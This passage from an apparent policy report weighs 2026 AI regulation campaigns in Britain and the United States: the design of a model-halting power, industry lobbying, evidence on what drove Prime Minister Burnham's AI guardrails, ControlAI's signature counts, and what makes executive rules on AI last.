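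Zvi's best objection is that the draft would make officials persuade a judge before a model stopped running, and they might not have time if the system was copying itself or attacking a power grid. He would let the government halt the model first and argue in court afterwards. Cimino worries that a power to halt models is easy to abuse. The Commerce Department's June order on Claude Fable 5 supports both views, since officials acted quickly but never published their legal basis. A law could allow an immediate halt that lapsed after a few days unless a judge extended it.

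Cimino also said the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. This is hard to reconcile with the reported clause that would bar every department except Commerce from suspending a model. Commerce might still be able to repeat its June order under export law, but a future president could find it harder to act through a different agency.

The episode gives mixed evidence on whether a divided industry helps campaigners. Anthropic's support makes it harder for other companies to claim that mandatory testing would ruin them, and Amodei and Anthropic have put money behind politicians and groups that want stricter rules. (Anthropic donated to a non-profit linked to Public First on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.) But on the details that would restrict Anthropic most, its draft looked much like what any regulated company might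 write. One federal standard would be cheaper to follow than several state laws, and a high threshold would rarely stop a product.

Campaigners can use Anthropic's support to argue that binding rules are practical without accepting its draft as the limit. In response to criticism, the company said it was working on stricter incident reporting and on ways to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

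### The case for industry involvement

Companies argue that rules written without their input will not work. A badly drafted rule might count the wrong kind of computing, demand a test that nobody knows how to run, or require a company to publish details that would help hackers. Technology groups also complain that following different rules in each American state is expensive and makes no one safer. These are reasonable concerns. Even a strict regulator has to ask developers how they store model weights before it can write a useful rule on protecting them.

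Research on American rulemaking gives this argument some support. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found that agencies made a change more than half the time when a comment asked them to clarify wording, but accepted requests for a change of policy much less often. Some of what companies contribute therefore presumably just makes rules clearer, which helps everyone who has to obey or enforce them.

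But the need for technical advice does not justify private meetings about whether a rule should exist. The companies know their own systems better than anyone else does, but they know much less about how much risk the public should accept. Their advice also tends to mix the two subjects, because a developer that dislikes a rule has an incentive to call it unworkable. A minister can reduce the problem by putting technical questions to the companies in writing, publishing the answers and asking AISI or outside researchers to check them. Campaigners who cannot match the industry's 639 meetings could then at least read the answers and reply to them.

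## Judging whether a campaign caused a decision and whether the decision will last

A company's meeting with a minister does not prove that the company changed the minister's mind, and campaigners' claims of influence need the same caution. Campaign groups have to report successes to keep their donors and volunteers, so they are tempted to take credit for anything that happened after they started work. It helps to be clear about what the campaign obtained before asking what caused the decision.

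### Four outcomes that campaigns often merge

A campaign gets attention when politicians or journalists discuss its issue, as the House of Lords did in its two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. It gets an endorsement when someone publicly agrees with its demand, and a voluntary commitment when a company promises to change what it does. Only a binding rule lets an authority punish a company that fails to make the change.

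Endorsements are easy to overrate. In December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians backed ControlAI's call for regulation, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, but the technology department insisted that AI was already regulated. Ten Nobel laureates signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, but Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* notes that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who could have turned it into a voluntary commitment, did not. Even a governing party's endorsement may not produce a bill. Labour promised one in its manifesto, and LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blamed "competing priorities" for its absence.

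WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. This is a small version of what PauseAI wants, but Anthropic chose the length and could shorten it without breaking any law. In his announcement that day, Burnham endorsed four principles and asked for voluntary commitments. According to enikos.gr, some people in his government expect to start with standards that the companies largely police themselves and to seek a formal agreement on regulation later. If only the self-policed standards are achieved, campaigners will have another voluntary commitment.

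A voluntary commitment sometimes leads to a rule. In 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and the next year California required large developers to do so. But a promise can also give a government a reason not to legislate.

### How process tracing works

Process tracing is a way of judging what caused a single event. The researcher lists the possible causes, works out what evidence each would have left behind, and looks for it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two of the standard tests in the 1990s.

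A claim that fails a hoop test can be rejected, but passing does little to confirm it. For example, if a group says it persuaded a minister, its argument must have reached him, directly or through someone else, before he decided. Passing a smoking-gun test would strongly confirm the claim, for instance if an email showed the minister telling officials to rewrite a draft because of the group's briefing. Failing that test does little to disprove the claim, since most influence leaves no such email.

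Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a campaign caused a decision. In a hoop test, she looks for evidence that would turn up 95 per cent of the time if the campaign was the cause and 60 per cent of the time if it wasn't. Finding it raises her estimate only to 28 per cent, but not finding it cuts the estimate to 3 per cent. In a smoking-gun test, she looks for evidence that would turn up 20 per cent of the time if the campaign was the cause and 1 per cent of the time if it wasn't. Finding it raises her estimate from 20 to 83 per cent, but not finding it lowers the estimate only to 17 per cent.

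### What caused Burnham's shift?

Burnham's position changed in at least two steps, which may have had different causes. By 22 September 2026 he had promised to seek a global AI agreement through the G20. On 30 November he warned MPs about losing control of AI and announced his guardrails and Cabinet committee. The main possible causes are campaigning, the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), AISI's advice and the AI companies' own warnings.

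The cyberattack came two months after the September promise, so it fails the hoop test as a cause of that promise. It passes for the November announcement, and it plainly explains the reviews of government cyber defences. According to enikos.gr, one source told Politico that the attack made Burnham feel things were getting serious. If the anonymous source is right, that would be close to a smoking gun for the timing. The attack explains the guardrails less well, because nobody had lost control of a system.

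AISI's letter probably did not persuade Burnham to intervene, because he was already planning to when he asked for it. The same source said that he asked the institute to write down its most serious concerns in time for the hearing, and Self (2026) reports in *Burnham* that he also asked it to publish the result. AISI's earlier advice may well have persuaded him, but it is not public.

The companies' warnings pass the hoop test for both steps. On 9 September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to LBC. His colleague Jacob Coxon had just resigned with a similar warning. Less than two weeks later, Burnham said that warnings from people who know about AI had made him think again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). His guardrail on independent experts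 also resembles the independent evaluators in Amodei's November principles. But a prime minister would rather credit experts than a lobby group, so his explanation is only weak evidence that campaigners did not matter.

The best evidence for campaigners is the September letter from MPs and peers, because Burnham promised to act on its G20 request within two weeks. But Liz Kendall, who was technology secretary until the summer, told Politico that the government had discussed putting AI at the centre of the presidency before Burnham took office. The idea therefore can't have come from the letter, though the letter may have encouraged him to keep it.

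Both the signatories and a senior figure close to the government's discussions used the phrase "coalition of the willing", but this does not prove that the campaign caused the decision either. People in Downing Street could easily have picked up the phrase from a "Coalition of the Willing" meeting on Ukraine, which the Prime Minister's Office mentioned in a November announcement about Burnham co-chairing it.

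The decision may have had other causes. Burnham's allies told Politico that no single event changed his mind, and that the leaders of Canada and France, intelligence officials and King Charles were among those who had impressed on him the power of AI. Some officials suspected, more cynically, that he needed a news story for a 90-minute hearing.

Burnham probably spoke when he did because of the attack, but repeated warnings from AISI and the industry probably had more influence on what he said. Campaigners may have contributed to the September promise, directly or by persuading people around him, but no public evidence shows that either step depended on them.

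| Evidence | What it could settle | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers' meeting records | Whether campaigners reached Burnham or his ministers before each step | Partly. Departments publish lists quarterly, and the list covering November was not due until 2027 |
| Drafts of the guardrails | Whose ideas and wording officials used | No. Officials can often refuse information requests about how they made policy |
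| AISI's earlier advice | Whether the institute had persuaded Burnham before the attack | No. Only the letter of 29 November is public |
| Officials' testimony | What Burnham said privately as his view changed | Partly. There are his own statements and anonymous press accounts |

The drafts would be especially useful. Burnham and his team reportedly rushed to finish the guardrails over the weekend before the hearing, so a researcher might need to interview only a few people to learn where each guardrail came from.

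### Comparing ControlAI's signatures with other campaigns

The 2026 comparison by lgonza and a co-author, who have ties to ControlAI, measures only how quickly campaigns recruited politicians (about 94 a year for ControlAI) and does not trace the cause of any decision. They chose the eight other campaigns for variety and describe them all as well known and relatively successful. Being compared with successful campaigns makes ControlAI's speed more impressive, but a sample without failed campaigns cannot show how often signatures lead to a law.

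The campaigns were also counting different things. The People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs in about a year, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, and Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. Results UK, an international development charity with 40 years of work behind it, counted members of the parliamentary groups it supports. Annual averages also tend to favour a young campaign like ControlAI, because the most sympathetic politicians usually sign first.

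ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour, a small climate group that the comparison treats as the most similar in structure, disappears if one counts only MPs. ControlAI won over about 46 MPs in 16 months and Zero Hour won over 192 in about five and a half years, so both gained roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour did this with an estimated one or two parliamentary staff, compared with ControlAI's three, but it had more than 75,000 registered supporters and an issue that Parliament already took seriously. ControlAI started with no contacts and an unfamiliar issue, so matching that pace is still a considerable achievement.

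Even a fair count of signatures is a poor proxy for rules. Zero Hour has the support of 246 MPs and peers, but its Climate and Nature Bill has not become law. Support can also fall sharply at an election. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that signatures are not policy impact, and that some signatories might have reached the same view without ControlAI.

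The comparison also measures support in Parliament, but the government would have to introduce or back a binding rule. Meetings with ministers were closer to that decision. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, but only about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, against 28 for all the non-industry groups combined. A better test of a campaign's progress would be whether ministers accepted any of its wording into a bill or regulation. ControlAI's shutdown amendment would have met that test if the government had agreed to it.

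### What makes an executive rule last

A rule is more likely to last if a statute clearly authorises it. Otherwise a court can strike it down, as happened with the 2024 net neutrality rules, or a successor may be able to withdraw it with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's AI order.

A decision is also more likely to last if the agency finishes the legal procedure. An American agency that wants to repeal a final rule normally has to go through rulemaking again and give good reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the Reagan administration had acted unlawfully by dropping a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts without adequate explanation. Biden's officials never finished their AI reporting rule, so it lacked this protection. But Congress can use a simplified procedure to cancel recently completed rules by simple majority if the president agrees, and it cancelled more than a dozen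 that way in 2017. Campaigners therefore have reason to press for a final rule well before an election.

Companies sometimes defend a rule once they have paid to comply with it. By 2018, American power companies had spent more than $18 billion to meet limits on mercury pollution, and that year they asked the Environmental Protection Agency to keep the limits. In 2020 the agency withdrew part of the legal justification for the limits but left them in place. A rule that made AI developers hire testers and build reporting systems might give them a similar but weaker reason to defend it. A pause would instead give developers a reason to seek repeal, because they would have spent little on complying and would gain a great deal if the pause ended.

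A rule also needs an agency with enough staff to enforce it, because a company has less reason to obey a reporting duty if nobody reads the reports. In February 2025 the Trump administration told employees of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to stop most of their work, although the laws they enforced had not changed.

Support from more than one party protects a rule when power changes hands. Net neutrality lacked such support, and the FCC reversed itself when its majority changed. Britain's Climate Change Act passed almost unanimously in 2008 and was still in force in 2026. But such support can fade. In 2025 the Conservative leader promised to repeal the Act. An international agreement also needs support across governments. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain's G20 effort needs both the United States and China.

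None of these conditions is strictly necessary. Europe's moratorium on modified crops lasted about five years without any legal instrument behind it.

| Case | Instrument | Binding? | Time in force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York fracking ban | State regulatory decision | Yes | Almost five years | A statute made the ban permanent in 2020 |
| EU crop moratorium | Governments' votes and declarations | No, but sales needed approval | About five years | The Commission resumed approvals |
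| Net neutrality, 2015 | Agency rule | Yes | Three years | A new FCC majority repealed it |
| Net neutrality, 2024 | Agency rule | Yes, on paper | Never took effect | A court struck it down |
| Landmine treaty | Treaty | Yes, for its members | Since 1999 | Still in force, but some members are leaving |
| Biden's AI reporting requirement | Executive order under a statute | Yes | 15 months | Trump revoked it |
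| India's permission rule | Ministry advisory | Doubtful | Two weeks | The ministry replaced it |
| Australia's AI guardrails | Government proposal | No | Never took effect | The government dropped it |
| Meta's training pause in Europe | Company decision | No | Just over 11 months | Meta resumed training with safeguards |
| Brazil's order against Meta | Regulator's order | Yes | Just over eight weeks for adults' data | The regulator accepted Meta's plan |
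| X's undertaking in Ireland | Promise to a court | Yes | Since August 2024 | Still in force for one batch of data |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary code under the AI Act | The Act is; the code isn't | Since August 2025 | Still in use |
| Order on Claude Fable 5 | Private Commerce Department order | Yes, though no court tested it | Nearly three weeks | Anthropic restored access |
| White House Accord | Agreement with six companies | No | Since September 2026 | Still in effect |
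| Burnham's guardrails | Prime minister's statement | No | Not a rule | Awaiting G20 talks |

Biden's requirement, India's advisory and the order on Claude Fable 5 all came from executives acting without new legislation. The longest lasted 15 months, and all three ended without a legislative vote. Most of the AI measures still in force are less than two years old and have not been through a change of government, so it is too early to say they will last.
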